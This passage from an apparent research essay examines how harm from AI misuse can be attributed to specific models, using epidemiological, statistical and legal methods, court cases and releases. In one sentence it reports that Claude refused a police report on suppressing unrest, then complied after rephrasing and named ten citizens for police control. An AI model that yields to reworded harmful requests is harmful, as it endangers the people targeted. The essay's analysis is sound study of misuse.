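Attackers may not know which model they used. Anthropic found a fraudulent reseller whose customers paid for Claude and got a different model. It also found that the Chinese company Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its own Kimi models. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought Kimi was analyzing camera footage of a person under surveillance. An investigator who relied on what the customer said would have blamed the wrong model. Errors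 like this attribute harm to the wrong model but don't change the estimate of AI's total effect.

Undetected cases make the estimated total too low and can make careful developers look worse than careless ones. Suppose models A and B each help with 50 attacks, and A's developer detects 30 of them while B's detects five. A would appear to be involved in six times as many attacks. For an open-weight model, there may be no records at all. Undetected cases can also distort the *average* effect, depending on who escapes detection. If skilled attackers hide better and need less help, the detected cases will exaggerate how much the model typically helps.

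Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count wild animals, can estimate how many cases have gone undetected. Suppose a developer finds 40 operations that use its model, outside investigators find 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The developer has found 12 of the investigators' 30, or 40%. If it finds the same share of all operations, the total is about 100.

The method assumes that the two lists are independent, but investigators share tips with developers, and ignoring those tips makes the estimate of undetected cases too low. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from outside researchers, and a Kenyan one through a tip from OpenAI. If six of the 12 shared cases had come from tips, the developer would have found only 34 operations by itself, six of which were also among the investigators' 30. The estimated total would then be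 170 instead of 100.

Banned users can regain access to a model, which complicates estimates based on bans. An investigator who assumes that the harm stopped when the account closed will overestimate what the ban prevented. The operator of the platform for virologists described earlier regained access to Claude within days of a ban, and a propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts. Investigators can also underestimate the model's effect. Suppose a fraud ring steals $100,000 a month both before and after a ban, but soon resumes using the same model through new accounts. An investigator who concludes from the unchanged losses that the model made no difference would underestimate its effect, possibly by a lot, because the ring used the model in both periods.

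Estimates of the damage often come from the attackers. A Cambodian romance scam seemed to be taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI knew this mainly from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT and could not verify it. A Turkish company that sold election manipulation in Malaysia had a dashboard showing millions of views, which Anthropic could not confirm either. Attackers who report to a boss or sell to a client have a reason to exaggerate, so these figures are more likely to be too high than too low.

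### Counts and shares

A count of cases can rise because harm has grown or because people have become better at finding it. For example, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, an article on the French news site Clubic (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

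The number of recorded flaws more than doubled from 2025 to 2026, while the share exploited stayed about the same. Multiplying the two gives roughly 1,400 exploited flaws in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025, an increase that is not visible in the share alone. The 2026 share might also be too low, because attackers have had less time to exploit flaws recorded in the autumn.

Even the number of exploited flaws does not measure harm from AI, because many people who use AI to look for flaws want to fix them. Some flaws that defenders recorded in 2026 might otherwise have stayed open until a criminal found them. Others might never have been found, and attackers exploited them only because publication drew attention to them. The first group makes AI's net effect on exploitation smaller than the rise in exploited flaws, and the second group adds to that effect. Neither the count nor the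 share shows which group is larger, or which models people used.

Misuse reports similarly need to include how many accounts the company examined and how thoroughly. If Anthropic banned 1,600 accounts for malicious cyber activity next year instead of 832, the increase could come from more criminals, more customers or better detection, and this information would help distinguish between them. Anthropic came closer to providing it in biology, when it searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the company chose the group before counting what its members were doing, it could report what was typical as well as what was alarming.

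### Tracing outputs and matching cases

Developers can sometimes recognize their model's output in published text. OpenAI found an article about an alleged Russian cult leader that was almost identical to text from ChatGPT, except that someone had removed the long dashes often associated with AI writing. Matches like this can help show that the model contributed, and with more data they could also help show how much difference it made.

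The Rybar campaign would suit such a study. A researcher could compare posts traced to ChatGPT with posts that people wrote for the same accounts in the same weeks, which would largely remove the effect of the accounts' popularity. If the traced posts averaged 12,000 views and the others 10,000, ChatGPT's text would seem to have added 2,000 views per post. This comparison could still miss most of the model's effect, because the model may help mainly by letting staff publish five times as many posts. Some of the comparison posts might also come from another company's model, which would make ChatGPT's advantage over human writers look too small or too large, depending on how good that model was.

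Style alone is weaker evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributed the attack code it found in May 2026 to AI partly because the code contained textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. The group was highly confident that the criminals had used a model and did not think it was Gemini, but it did not name another. This evidence could be used to estimate how much AI contributed to the attack, but not how much any one model did. The criminals had planned to use the code on many targets, and Google may have stopped them before they could.

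The code of PROMPTSPY, a piece of Android malware, shows that it uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The malware sends the model a description of the phone's screen and taps where the model's output indicates. Google could in principle measure Gemini's effect by comparing what infected phones did before and after cutting off the malware's access. But the operators can send the malware a new access key, so the period without Gemini might be very short.

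Where tracing is impossible, researchers could match crimes in which the offender used AI with similar crimes in which the offender did not. For fraud, they would compare cases of the same type, from the same months, with victims of similar age and wealth. They could start with the FBI's data. Complaints that mentioned AI in 2025 reported average losses of about $40,000, but AI may be more common in the kinds of scam that already cost victims most.

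Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, so comparing losses from scams recorded as using AI with losses from other scams would probably understate AI's effect. Suppose victims lose an average of $40,000 to scams that use AI and $20,000 to scams that don't, but half of the scams recorded as not using AI did use it. The average loss in that group would be $30,000, so AI would appear to add $10,000 per victim instead of $20,000.

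Refusals could provide better matches. Some developers screen requests with a classifier, a program that scores how dangerous each request looks and blocks those above a threshold. Requests just above and just below the threshold look almost equally dangerous, so the people who sent them should be similar too. Comparing what the two groups did next, a method called regression discontinuity design, would approximate a randomized trial with real attackers instead of volunteers.

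Developers already have the scores, but they rarely learn what happens after a user leaves. Anthropic says it loses sight of an influence campaign once the campaign goes live. Blocked users can also try again. In one case, Claude refused to produce a Chinese police report on suppressing unrest, then complied when the user rephrased the request, and named ten citizens for the police to control. The more often blocked users succeed on a later attempt or switch to another model, the smaller the measured difference between the groups will be. That difference would still be a sound estimate of the initial refusal's effect, but it would understate what the model adds.

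### Sudden changes in access

A ban, a withdrawal or a new feature changes many people's access to a model at once, for reasons that usually have little to do with any one attacker. A researcher can then use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in harm where access changed with the change in harm where it did not.

Suppose a country bans model A, and frauds by people based there fall from 500 a month to 430. In a similar country without a ban, they rise by 5%, from 400 to 420. If frauds in the first country would also have risen by 5% without the ban, to 525, then the ban prevented 95 a month, or 18%. A before-and-after comparison would have found only 70. Because people in the first country could still use other models, the estimate already accounts for them switching, which experiments that compare a model with an internet search leave out.

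Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used this design in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* to study Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023. They compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries, using data on more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Meanwhile, Italians increased their use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions.

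The quick recovery makes the result hard to interpret. Programmers may have found other ways to do the work, which would mean ChatGPT was replaceable. But they may also have gone back to ChatGPT by hiding their location, in which case the ban hardly reduced their access. A ban's effect on criminals would be even harder to interpret, since many already hide their location. The Russian and Iranian groups in the developers' reports were using ChatGPT and Claude from countries where the companies don't offer them.

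A study of misuse would also need to know where the attackers are, but police usually record where the victims are. If criminals in Italy lose access and their victims live in Germany, a fall in fraud would appear in the German figures. Comparing victim numbers in the two countries could then make the ban look useless or even harmful. This is less of a problem for local crimes, such as the harassment of classmates or former partners, because offender and victim usually live in the same country.

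### The Grok episode

The misuse of xAI's Grok model in early 2026 is an unusually promising test of these methods. In late December 2025, the social network X added a button that let users have Grok edit pictures posted by other people. Many users made sexualized images of women, and some made them of children. *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, estimates from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. On January 9, 2026, X limited the tool to paying subscribers, and five days later it announced further restrictions on editing pictures of real people.

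Several of the usual obstacles to attribution are absent in this case. The model is known because Grok itself posted the images on X. The image is most of the harm, so a researcher does not have to trace how a model's answer led to a break-in or a theft. Access also changed twice within a week, on known dates.

The 3 million figure does not show how many similar images people would have made without Grok, using other tools such as existing "nudify" apps. Grok's excess fraction would be below 50% only if users would have made more than 1.5 million of those images elsewhere in the same 11 days. That seems unlikely because the button was free and took almost no effort, and much of its appeal to harassers was that the result appeared publicly under the victim's own post. But this is a judgment about users' motives, which the count does not measure. The count also includes sexualized images that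 do not show a real person or that the person shown agreed to, so the number of images that harmed someone is smaller.

The January 9 restriction created a possible comparison group, because free users lost the tool while paying subscribers kept it for several more days. A researcher with X's data could compare how the number of abusive images changed in each group. Some free users may have subscribed to keep using the tool, so the groups should be based on people's status before the announcement. Indonesia and Malaysia also blocked Grok that month, which would allow a comparison between countries.

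Counting images on X would not be enough, because users who lost access could make images with another app and share them in private chats. The estimate would then include harm that had only moved elsewhere. Complaints to victims' hotlines would capture some of that harm, but the news coverage that pushed X to act probably also encouraged more victims to come forward. If this raised complaints after the restriction, the restriction would look less effective than it was.

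The episode would also give a better estimate of the button's effect than of the model's. Grok could already make images before X added the button, and it kept making them after the restrictions, so comparing the weeks before, during and after the episode would measure the harm from offering image editing to everyone on X with weak limits. The same model with stricter limits might have done far less harm.

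## Dividing harm among models that would each have been enough

In the Grok episode, one model made all the images, so nobody had to divide the harm among models. But many attackers use several models, or could. If any one of those models would have been enough, the usual legal test for causation gives the strange result that none of them caused the harm, because removing any single one would not have prevented it.

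Under the but-for test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. Suppose an attacker runs two programs against a company's server at the same moment. Model A wrote one and model B wrote the other, and either program would have broken in alone. Removing one program would not have stopped the break-in, so by the but-for test neither model caused it, even though the attack would have failed with neither program. This is called overdetermination, which means that two or more causes are each sufficient for the same harm.

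In the worked example, 20 of 1,000 attacks succeed without AI, 50 succeed with either model and 56 with both. If neither model ever spoils an attack, these totals limit how many of the 56 successes either model could have brought about alone:

| What the attack needs | Least possible overlap | Most possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 20 | 20 |
| Either model | 24 | 30 |
| Model A in particular | 6 | 0 |
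| Model B in particular | 6 | 0 |
| Both models together | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 56 | 56 |

The totals fit either column and anything in between. So between 24 and 30 of the successful attacks would still have succeeded if only A or only B had been unavailable, but not if both had been.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

The American legal scholar Richard Wright developed an alternative in the 1980s. On his account, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS), meaning a set of conditions that all actually held and were together enough for the outcome. These sets closely resemble Rothman's causal pies. In the break-in with two programs, one set consists of the attacker, the unfixed server and A's program. The rest of that set is not enough without A's program, so A is a cause. B is also a cause, because its program is necessary in the same way to the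 set that contains it.

More often, an attacker uses one model but could have used another. Suppose he breaks in with a program from A and never asks B for one. Under the but-for test, A is still not a cause, because he would have turned to B. Under the NESS test, A is a cause and B is not, because B never supplied a program that could complete a sufficient set of conditions. B's availability can therefore reduce the harm that A adds, but A still helped cause the break-in. Epidemiologists would call the break-in an etiologic case but not an excess case.

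The NESS test also handles causes that are too small to produce the harm alone. Suppose 5,000 fake calls in a day are enough to overwhelm a bank's fraud desk, and a fraud ring places 7,000, using seven models for 1,000 calls each. If any one model were removed, there would still be 6,000 calls, so none of the seven is a cause under the but-for test. But all seven are causes under the NESS test, because each model's calls are a necessary part of some set of exactly 5,000. Wright used a similar example about factories polluting a river.

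The test does not settle how much each cause contributed. If one model placed 6,000 of the calls and another placed 1,000, both would pass, because the second model's calls complete a set with 4,000 of the first's. Wright accepted this result. It seems right about whether the second model played a part, but it does not help someone who has to divide the bank's losses.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a graded measure of responsibility in 2004. They count how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a given cause, add one, and divide one by the result. With two programs that would each have worked, one would have to be removed before the outcome depended on the other, so each model's degree of responsibility is 1/2. With seven models and a threshold of five, two would have to be removed, so each model's degree is 1/3. Those seven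 degrees add up to 7/3, which is more than one, so they don't divide the harm either.

### Why separate fractions do not add up

Calculating an excess fraction for each model and adding the results does not solve the problem, because the sum can differ from the fraction for AI as a whole. In the worked example, AI as a whole accounts for 36 of the 56 successes, or 64%. A model's leave-one-out contribution is the harm that would vanish if only that model were removed. For A and B it is 6 attacks each, or 11%, which makes 12 attacks, or 21%, together. The difference of 24 is the number of overdetermined attacks minus any that needed both models, which the sum counts twice.

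When models work only in combination, adding up their individual contributions overstates AI's share of the harm instead of understating it. Suppose 20 attacks succeed when attackers have neither model A nor model B, or only one of them, and 50 succeed when they have both. Removing either model would prevent 30 of the 50 attacks, or 60%. The two models' shares add up to 120%, although AI as a whole accounts for only 60%.

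Epidemiologists have seen totals above 100% for decades. In *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, Lee and Wu (2023) add up published fractions for five causes of death from esophageal cancer, including smoking at 39.1% and alcohol at 31.8%, and get 115.8%. Such totals count some cases twice, as with the break-in that needed both model A's code and an unfixed server. Statistical adjustment does not always prevent this. In *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, Mason and Tu (2008) cite a study of a childhood brain tumor in which two risk factors jointly accounted for 79.1% of cases, but their separate adjusted figures, 55.8% and 52.1%, add up to 107.9%.

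Each of these fractions can be a sound estimate of what removing one cause would achieve if everything else stayed the same, but the fractions are not shares of one total.

Some shares fail to add up correctly because they were calculated wrongly. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* (Erren and Morfeld, 2011) describes two exposures that nobody has together. One doubles the risk for 20% of people, and the other triples it for a different 30%. Levin's formula attributes 16.7% of cases to the first and 37.5% to the second, or 54.2% in total, but the two exposures jointly account for about 44%. The sum is too high because the formula treats everyone without one exposure as having the baseline risk, when some of them have the other exposure. Counting cases directly gives 11% and 33%, which add up to 44%.

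For AI models, even the direct count depends on what users would have done without the model. Suppose 200 attackers use only model A and succeed 4% of the time, and 300 use only model B and succeed 6% of the time. If A's users would otherwise have had no AI and succeeded 2% of the time, A accounts for 4 of their 8 successes. If they would have used B instead and done as well as its current users, they would have succeeded 12 times. A's leave-one-out contribution is then minus 4, because its availability kept those attackers from using a more dangerous model.

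Lee and Wu make the shares add up to exactly 100% by putting the joint effect in a separate category. Using figures on oral cancer deaths among Taiwanese men, they attribute 19.7% to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid alone, 27.1% to the interaction of the two and 34.7% to neither. By their count, ending betel chewing would prevent 45.6% of the deaths, which is the 18.5% from chewing alone plus the 27.1% from the interaction.

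This works well when misuse requires both models. In the example where only the combination helps, the method accurately attributes 60% of successes to the interaction and nothing to either model alone. But it assumes that no two sufficient causes are complete at the same moment, which rules out overdetermination. When A and B are substitutes, as in the original worked example, the formula attributes 54% to each model alone, 36% to the background and −43% to the interaction. These percentages still add up to 100%, but they couldn't be used to bill a developer. Lee and Wu also leave open how to divide an interaction's share among its causes, which is what a court or an insurer would most need to know.

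### Order of arrival and the Shapley share

The simplest way to make the shares add up is to count the models in order of release. If A came first, it raised the number of successes from 20 to 50, so its share is 30. B then raised the number from 50 to 56, so its share is 6. Each developer is responsible for the change its model made at the time of release, and the two shares add up to 36.

Epidemiologists do the same calculation in reverse, by removing causes one at a time. Eide and Gefeller introduced the sequential attributable fraction in 1995, and Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, define it in terms of counterfactuals. In words:

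sequential fraction = (cases left after removing earlier causes − cases left after also removing this one) ÷ actual cases

Removing A first prevents 6 of the 56 attacks, or 11%, and then removing B prevents another 30, or 54%. If B is removed first, B's share is 11% and A's is 54%. The total is 64% either way, and Ferguson and colleagues show that it never depends on the order. The individual shares can depend heavily on the order. In a study that Mason and Tu describe, smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough when it was calculated first, which left 10.0% for dust at work.

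If no order of arrival is more natural than another, an analyst can give each model its Shapley share, which is the harm it adds, averaged over every possible order. A adds 30 when it comes first and 6 when it comes second, so its share is 18, and so is B's. Dividing a model's share by the number of cases gives what epidemiologists call the average attributable fraction, which is 32% for each model here.

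| Rule | Substitutes (20, 50, 50, 56): A and B | Models that need each other (20, 20, 20, 50): A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 6 and 6 | 30 and 30 |
| Order of arrival, A first | 30 and 6 | 0 and 30 |
| Shapley share | 18 and 18 | 15 and 15 |
| Harm to divide | 36 | 30 |

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley showed in 1953 that only this average meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total harm, two models that add the same harm to every combination get equal shares, a model that never adds harm gets no share, and shares of separate harms can be added together. People who find these conditions fair have a strong reason to accept the rule, but the conditions concern only how much harm each combination produces, so a developer's precautions count only to the extent that they change those amounts.

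Dividing harm by order of arrival favors latecomers when models are substitutes. A developer who expects a similar rival could cut its share from 30 to 6 by releasing second, and since leading developers often release within weeks of each other, a short delay could determine who gets the larger share. The smaller share is partly justified because the second release added only 6. But if A's developer later withdrew A, B alone would keep the total at 50 instead of 20, and a share of 6 would badly understate B's contribution. When models add harm only in combination, the later developer gets the whole 30 and the first gets nothing.

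The order might instead follow cause and effect, which Mason and Tu recommend for risk factors that influence each other, such as smoking in pregnancy, which can lower a baby's birth weight. If B is a distilled copy that could not have existed without A, this order attributes all 36 additional attacks to A, as in the earlier calculation for A's release. It attributes none to the developer who chose to make the copy, although removing B alone would prevent 6 attacks.

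Ferguson and colleagues handle such chains by letting the other causes change when one is removed. In data on ten risk factors for stroke, inactivity's average share was 19.5% when the calculation included its effects on blood pressure and weight, and 16.5% when it did not. The ten shares totaled 88.6% either way.

### Who counts as a contributor

The Shapley share avoids the problem of order but depends on how an analyst counts the contributors. Suppose A and B are perfect substitutes, so that 50 attacks succeed whether attackers have one or both. That is 30 more than with neither model, so each model's share is 15. If A's developer then releases a second model almost identical to A, each of the three models gets a share of 10. That developer's total rises from 15 to 20 and its rival's falls from 15 to 10, even though the number of successful attacks is still 50.

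A developer would not want to raise its own share in this way, but its rival would benefit without having done anything. The incentive is worse when an attack needs both developers' models, because a developer can then lower its own share by releasing a redundant model. If an attack takes B together with either of two near-copies from A's developer, B's share of the 30 rises to 20 and the copies get 5 each, which cuts the total for A's developer from 15 to 10.

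Dividing the harm first among developers and then among each developer's models prevents both results. If the models are perfect substitutes, each developer's share stays at 15 attacks, however many copies it releases. This method is harder to apply to open-weight models because other people can release altered versions. If a hundred people each published a slightly changed copy of A, and the analyst counted every copy separately, B's share would fall to about 0.3 attacks. Treating all the copies as one family brings B's share back to 15, but someone then has to decide how much a model must change before it no longer belongs to the family, and whether A's developer should be held responsible for what the others did.

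The analyst also chooses whether to count the attackers. If they are counted as a single contributor, without whom there would be no attacks, the Shapley calculation divides all 56 successes among three contributors. The attackers get 42 and each model gets 7 instead of 18. Adding the companies that failed to fix their servers would lower the models' shares again. The 18 is a share of only the harm that AI added, while the 7 is a share of the whole harm, divided among the attackers and the models. Neither is the one true figure, so a published Shapley share means little without a list of the contributors it counts.

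The calculation also requires numbers for situations that never occurred. Two models can be present or absent in four combinations, and ten models in 1,024, only one of which exists at a time. Ferguson and colleagues made the computation manageable by sampling 10,000 of the more than 3.6 million possible orders of their ten risk factors. It is harder to know how many attacks would succeed in each combination. Mason and Tu quote an objection by Rowe and colleagues that it is unrealistic to remove one risk factor completely while the others stay the same. Complete removal is sometimes realistic for AI models, since a developer can withdraw a closed model, but use of the other models would certainly change. The worked example avoids the objection only because its four totals already include the effects of any switching between models.

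### Smoking, asbestos and the choice of a rule

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, divide responsibility in individual cases, such as that of a worker who smoked, breathed in asbestos and developed lung cancer. In Norwegian data, the risk was 0.12% for people with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. The worker's risk would have been 85% lower without smoking and 79% lower without asbestos, so the two fractions, calculated separately, add up to 164%.

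Luo and colleagues sort workers by what would have happened to them under each combination of smoking and asbestos exposure, much as the table of attacks above does. If only one exposure mattered to a worker's cancer, they assign it all the responsibility. If the cancer needed both exposures, or either would have been enough, they assign half to each. If the cancer would have occurred anyway, they assign none to either. The average shares over all the possibilities are 51.77% for smoking, 45.57% for asbestos and 2.66% for other causes.

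Nobody can tell which kind of case a given worker is, and the data give only a range for how common each kind is. Between 67% and 79% of the cancers needed both exposures, and up to 12% were overdetermined. The shares are still exact, because the equal split makes the uncertainty cancel. The two columns of the attack table show why. In the left column, A gets half of the 24 overdetermined attacks plus the 6 that needed A, for a total of 18. In the right column, A gets half of the 30 overdetermined attacks plus half of the 6 that needed both models, which is also 18. This equals A's Shapley share, and the two methods always agree when there are two causes and an equal split.

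The result holds only if people with different exposures have the same underlying risk, neither exposure ever prevents the disease, and neither exposure affects the other. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI models, because attackers choose their tools, a model can spoil an attack, and one developer may train its model on the answers of another developer's model. Luo and colleagues also cover only two causes and describe the extension to three or more as challenging, while an attacker in late 2026 can choose among dozens of models.

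The equal split is itself a choice, and the paper calculates the worker's case under three other rules:

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split among active causes | 51.8% | 45.6% | 2.7% |
| Larger share for other causes | 32.5% | 30.1% | 37.4% |
| Harsher on smoking | 61.2–62.4% | 35.2–36.5% | 2.4% |
| Harsher on workplace exposure | 40.2–41.4% | 56.2–57.4% | 2.4% |

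Under the last two rules the uncertainty no longer cancels, but the ranges are only about 1.2 percentage points wide, while changing the rule moves smoking's share by up to 30 points. Better data would therefore do little to settle the dispute. Luo and colleagues say that choosing a rule requires judgment about the particular case and is outside the scope of their paper.

The rule that is harsher on workplaces is meant for cases where an employer's negligence seems more blameworthy than a worker's smoking. If a court applied it to the worked example because B's developer had been careless and A's had not, A would get about 12 attacks instead of 18, and B would get about 26. Two of B's 26 would come from the 20 attacks that needed no AI, because the rule assigns the negligent party a tenth of the cases that would have happened anyway. A court may have good reasons to do this, but the resulting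 shares reflect a judgment of conduct and should not appear in a table of causal estimates.

### How courts have divided harm

Courts dealt with harms that had several sufficient causes long before AI models existed, and many of the leading cases involved asbestos. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an American appeals court considered an insulation worker who had handled many companies' asbestos for more than 30 years. Nobody could say which fibers had made him ill. The court let the jury treat each company's product as a cause and held the companies jointly and severally liable, which means that a victim can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the others.

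English judges have divided harm when a disease worsens with the dose. In *Holtby v Brigham & Cowan* (2000), a man with asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, who had worked for several employers recovered 75% of his damages from the one he sued. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, does not become more severe with each exposure, so there is no obvious share of the harm to assign to each employer. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, and a victim can again recover full damages from one employer.

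*Sienkiewicz v Greif*, the 2011 case about doubled risk, shows the effect of that choice. A woman had breathed in asbestos both at work and from the general air. Luo and colleagues note that her work had raised her risk by only about 18%, an excess fraction of 15%, but the employer had to pay in full.

The harm from data theft can often be divided, like the harm from asbestosis. If one model helped copy 2,000 files and another helped copy 500, a court can start from those numbers. Paying a fraudulent invoice is more like mesothelioma. The victim either pays or does not, so any division of the harm has to come from a rule.

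Market-share liability arose from a different problem. Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage, and Sindell developed tumors years later. About 200 companies had made the drug using the same formula, and she could not show whose pills her mother took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed such a plaintiff to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay according to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills.

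The rule gets the amount a company owes wrong in almost every individual case, but the company's total across all cases is roughly right. Suppose 100 women each lose $1 million and a company made a tenth of the pills. It pays each woman $100,000, including about 90 whom it never harmed. Its total bill is $10 million, which is what it would have owed the ten women it did harm. The same court decided in 1988 that companies owe only their own shares, so a woman who can sue the companies that made 80% of the pills recovers 80% of her loss. New York's highest court went further in 1989 and refused to excuse a company even if it proved that it had not made a particular plaintiff's pills.

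Market-share liability addresses uncertainty about whose product caused a harm, not overdetermination. Each woman was harmed by one company's pills, but the court did not know which company's. In many AI cases, an investigator knows which models the attacker used, and the difficulty is that another model would have worked as well. The rule fits better when the model can't be identified, for instance when a victim has only the text of a scam and the scammer used an open-weight model that left no records.

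Even then, a developer's share of the market may be a poor guide to its share of the harm. The DES makers sold the same drug, whereas AI models differ greatly in their abilities and safeguards. Most American courts refused to use market shares in asbestos cases because some asbestos products were much more dangerous than others. Suppose developer A has 90% of customers but good safeguards and helps with 10 attacks, while developer B has 10% of customers and helps with 40. Dividing the harm by market share would attribute 45 of the 50 attacks to A. Using shares of detected misuse would be fairer in principle, but it would penalize developers for looking for misuse.

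Dividing harm by market share also leaves out the baseline, the harm that would have happened anyway. The rare cancer most closely linked to DES hardly ever occurs in young women who were not exposed to it, so it made sense to divide nearly all of those cases among the makers. But fraud and break-ins were common before AI. If A and B had equal market shares in the worked example and a court divided all 56 successes between them, each would pay for 28, compared with a Shapley share of 18. A court using the market-share rule would first have to subtract the attacks that would have succeeded without any model.

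Asbestos cases suggest another possible approach, because some American courts consider how often, how regularly and how close to the plaintiff a company's product was used. A developer's logs could supply similar counts. But message counts mostly measure a user's effort, as in the case of the bird flu researcher, whereas a fiber count measures a dose of something harmful. Developers could also point to a criminal who chose to cause the harm, which asbestos sellers could not, and a court dividing fault for a fraud would probably put most of it on the fraudster. Under joint and several liability, the developer might still have to pay the fraudster's share, since the fraudster is often missing and the developer has money.

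### Suits over the misuse of AI models

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether an AI model caused harm that its user deliberately did to someone else. In the suits that might produce such a ruling, the parties are still litigating other questions.

The largest group of suits concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which an 18-year-old ChatGPT user killed eight people. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 suits. The company argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn the police. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that on December 3 the judge ordered the release of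 most of the shooter's conversations. That order concerns public access to court records and does not address causation.

Much of the argument in these suits is about OpenAI's failure to contact the police after its safety system flagged the shooter's account in June 2025. On that claim, the relevant counterfactual is what the police would have done with a warning, and whether another chatbot would have given the same answers hardly matters. Rival models matter more to a claim that ChatGPT's advice helped the shooter. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer, and a court considering that advice might have to ask where else she could have found it.

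In another case, the plaintiffs say that ChatGPT encouraged a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the suit while a related case continued in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Courthouse News reports that the judge doubted the state case would settle the federal one, partly because what caused the mother's death and what caused her son's may be separate questions, but he did not rule on either.

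OpenAI has also asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Suits over Grok's sexualized images would raise fewer doubts about which model made the images, but they are also at an early stage. In one, the parties have argued over which terms of service the plaintiffs accepted, KQED reports. In another, the dispute in July was about moving the case to Texas, according to *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (Mealey's, 2026).

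A lawsuit over a suicide gives some idea of how developers may argue about causation. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, say that ChatGPT advised him on how to do it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and pointed to risk factors that he had said began several years before he used it. In a misuse case, a developer could similarly argue that the attacker was already capable and determined, or that another model would have given the same help.

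It is uncertain how far the second argument would succeed in California. Courts there generally ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, a test that California's Supreme Court preferred to a but-for instruction in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). Conduct can meet this test even when two independent causes would each have been enough. A case in which an attacker actually used two models would fit that description well. If the attacker used one model but could have used another, the developer of the first would be arguing that a rival's model could have provided the same help, and courts are usually reluctant to excuse a defendant on that ground. But "substantial" has no fixed percentage, so a jury that found a model to be a cause would still have to choose how to divide the damages.

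## Whether judging releases one by one hides the growth of total risk

Dividing harm among existing models does not settle whether their developers should have released them. Developers usually decide on releases one model at a time, and many ask how much risk a new model would add to what is already available. If each model adds only a little, every release can pass this test while the total risk keeps growing.

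Judging releases one by one can hide the growth of total risk, a problem the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Bengio and colleagues warn of it in the *International AI Safety Report*, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* repeats the warning for open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues shared the concern, even though they found that gpt-oss added little risk.

GovAI describes a "boiling frog" effect that concerns safeguards more than releases. A company whose competitor offers a similar model with weaker safeguards may weaken its own and judge, perhaps correctly, that this adds little risk. If many companies do the same, the small increases can add up to a large one that nobody decided to accept. GovAI also describes a faster version, in which one company drops its standards and the others quickly follow, so the least responsible developer sets the standard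 for everyone.

Medical researchers call a similar problem "biocreep". A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the standard one. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, explain that biocreep occurs when a slightly worse treatment passes and becomes the standard for the next trial. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives an example with four successive treatments that are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original, although none is more than about 14% less effective than the one before it.

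The warnings about AI describe what could happen, without measuring how much has happened. A simple example can at least show when they would be right.

### Ten releases that all pass

Suppose 20 of 1,000 attacks a year succeed without AI, as in the worked example, and developers then release ten models one after another. Each model adds 4 successful attacks a year, and a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 5. All ten pass, and the number of successful attacks rises to 60 a year. If the regulator had applied the limit of 5 to the total increase over the original 20, only the first release would have passed, because the second would have brought the increase to 8.

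The regulator's measurements missed nothing. Let R₀ be the number of successful attacks before the first release, R₁ the number after it, and so on. Then:

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (R₁₀ − R₉) = R₁₀ − R₀

When the increases are added together, each number between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels out. The ten increases of 4 therefore add up to 40, the growth from 20 to 60. Anyone who kept a running total would have known at every point how far the risk had risen. The risk tripled because the regulator's rule did not take that total into account.

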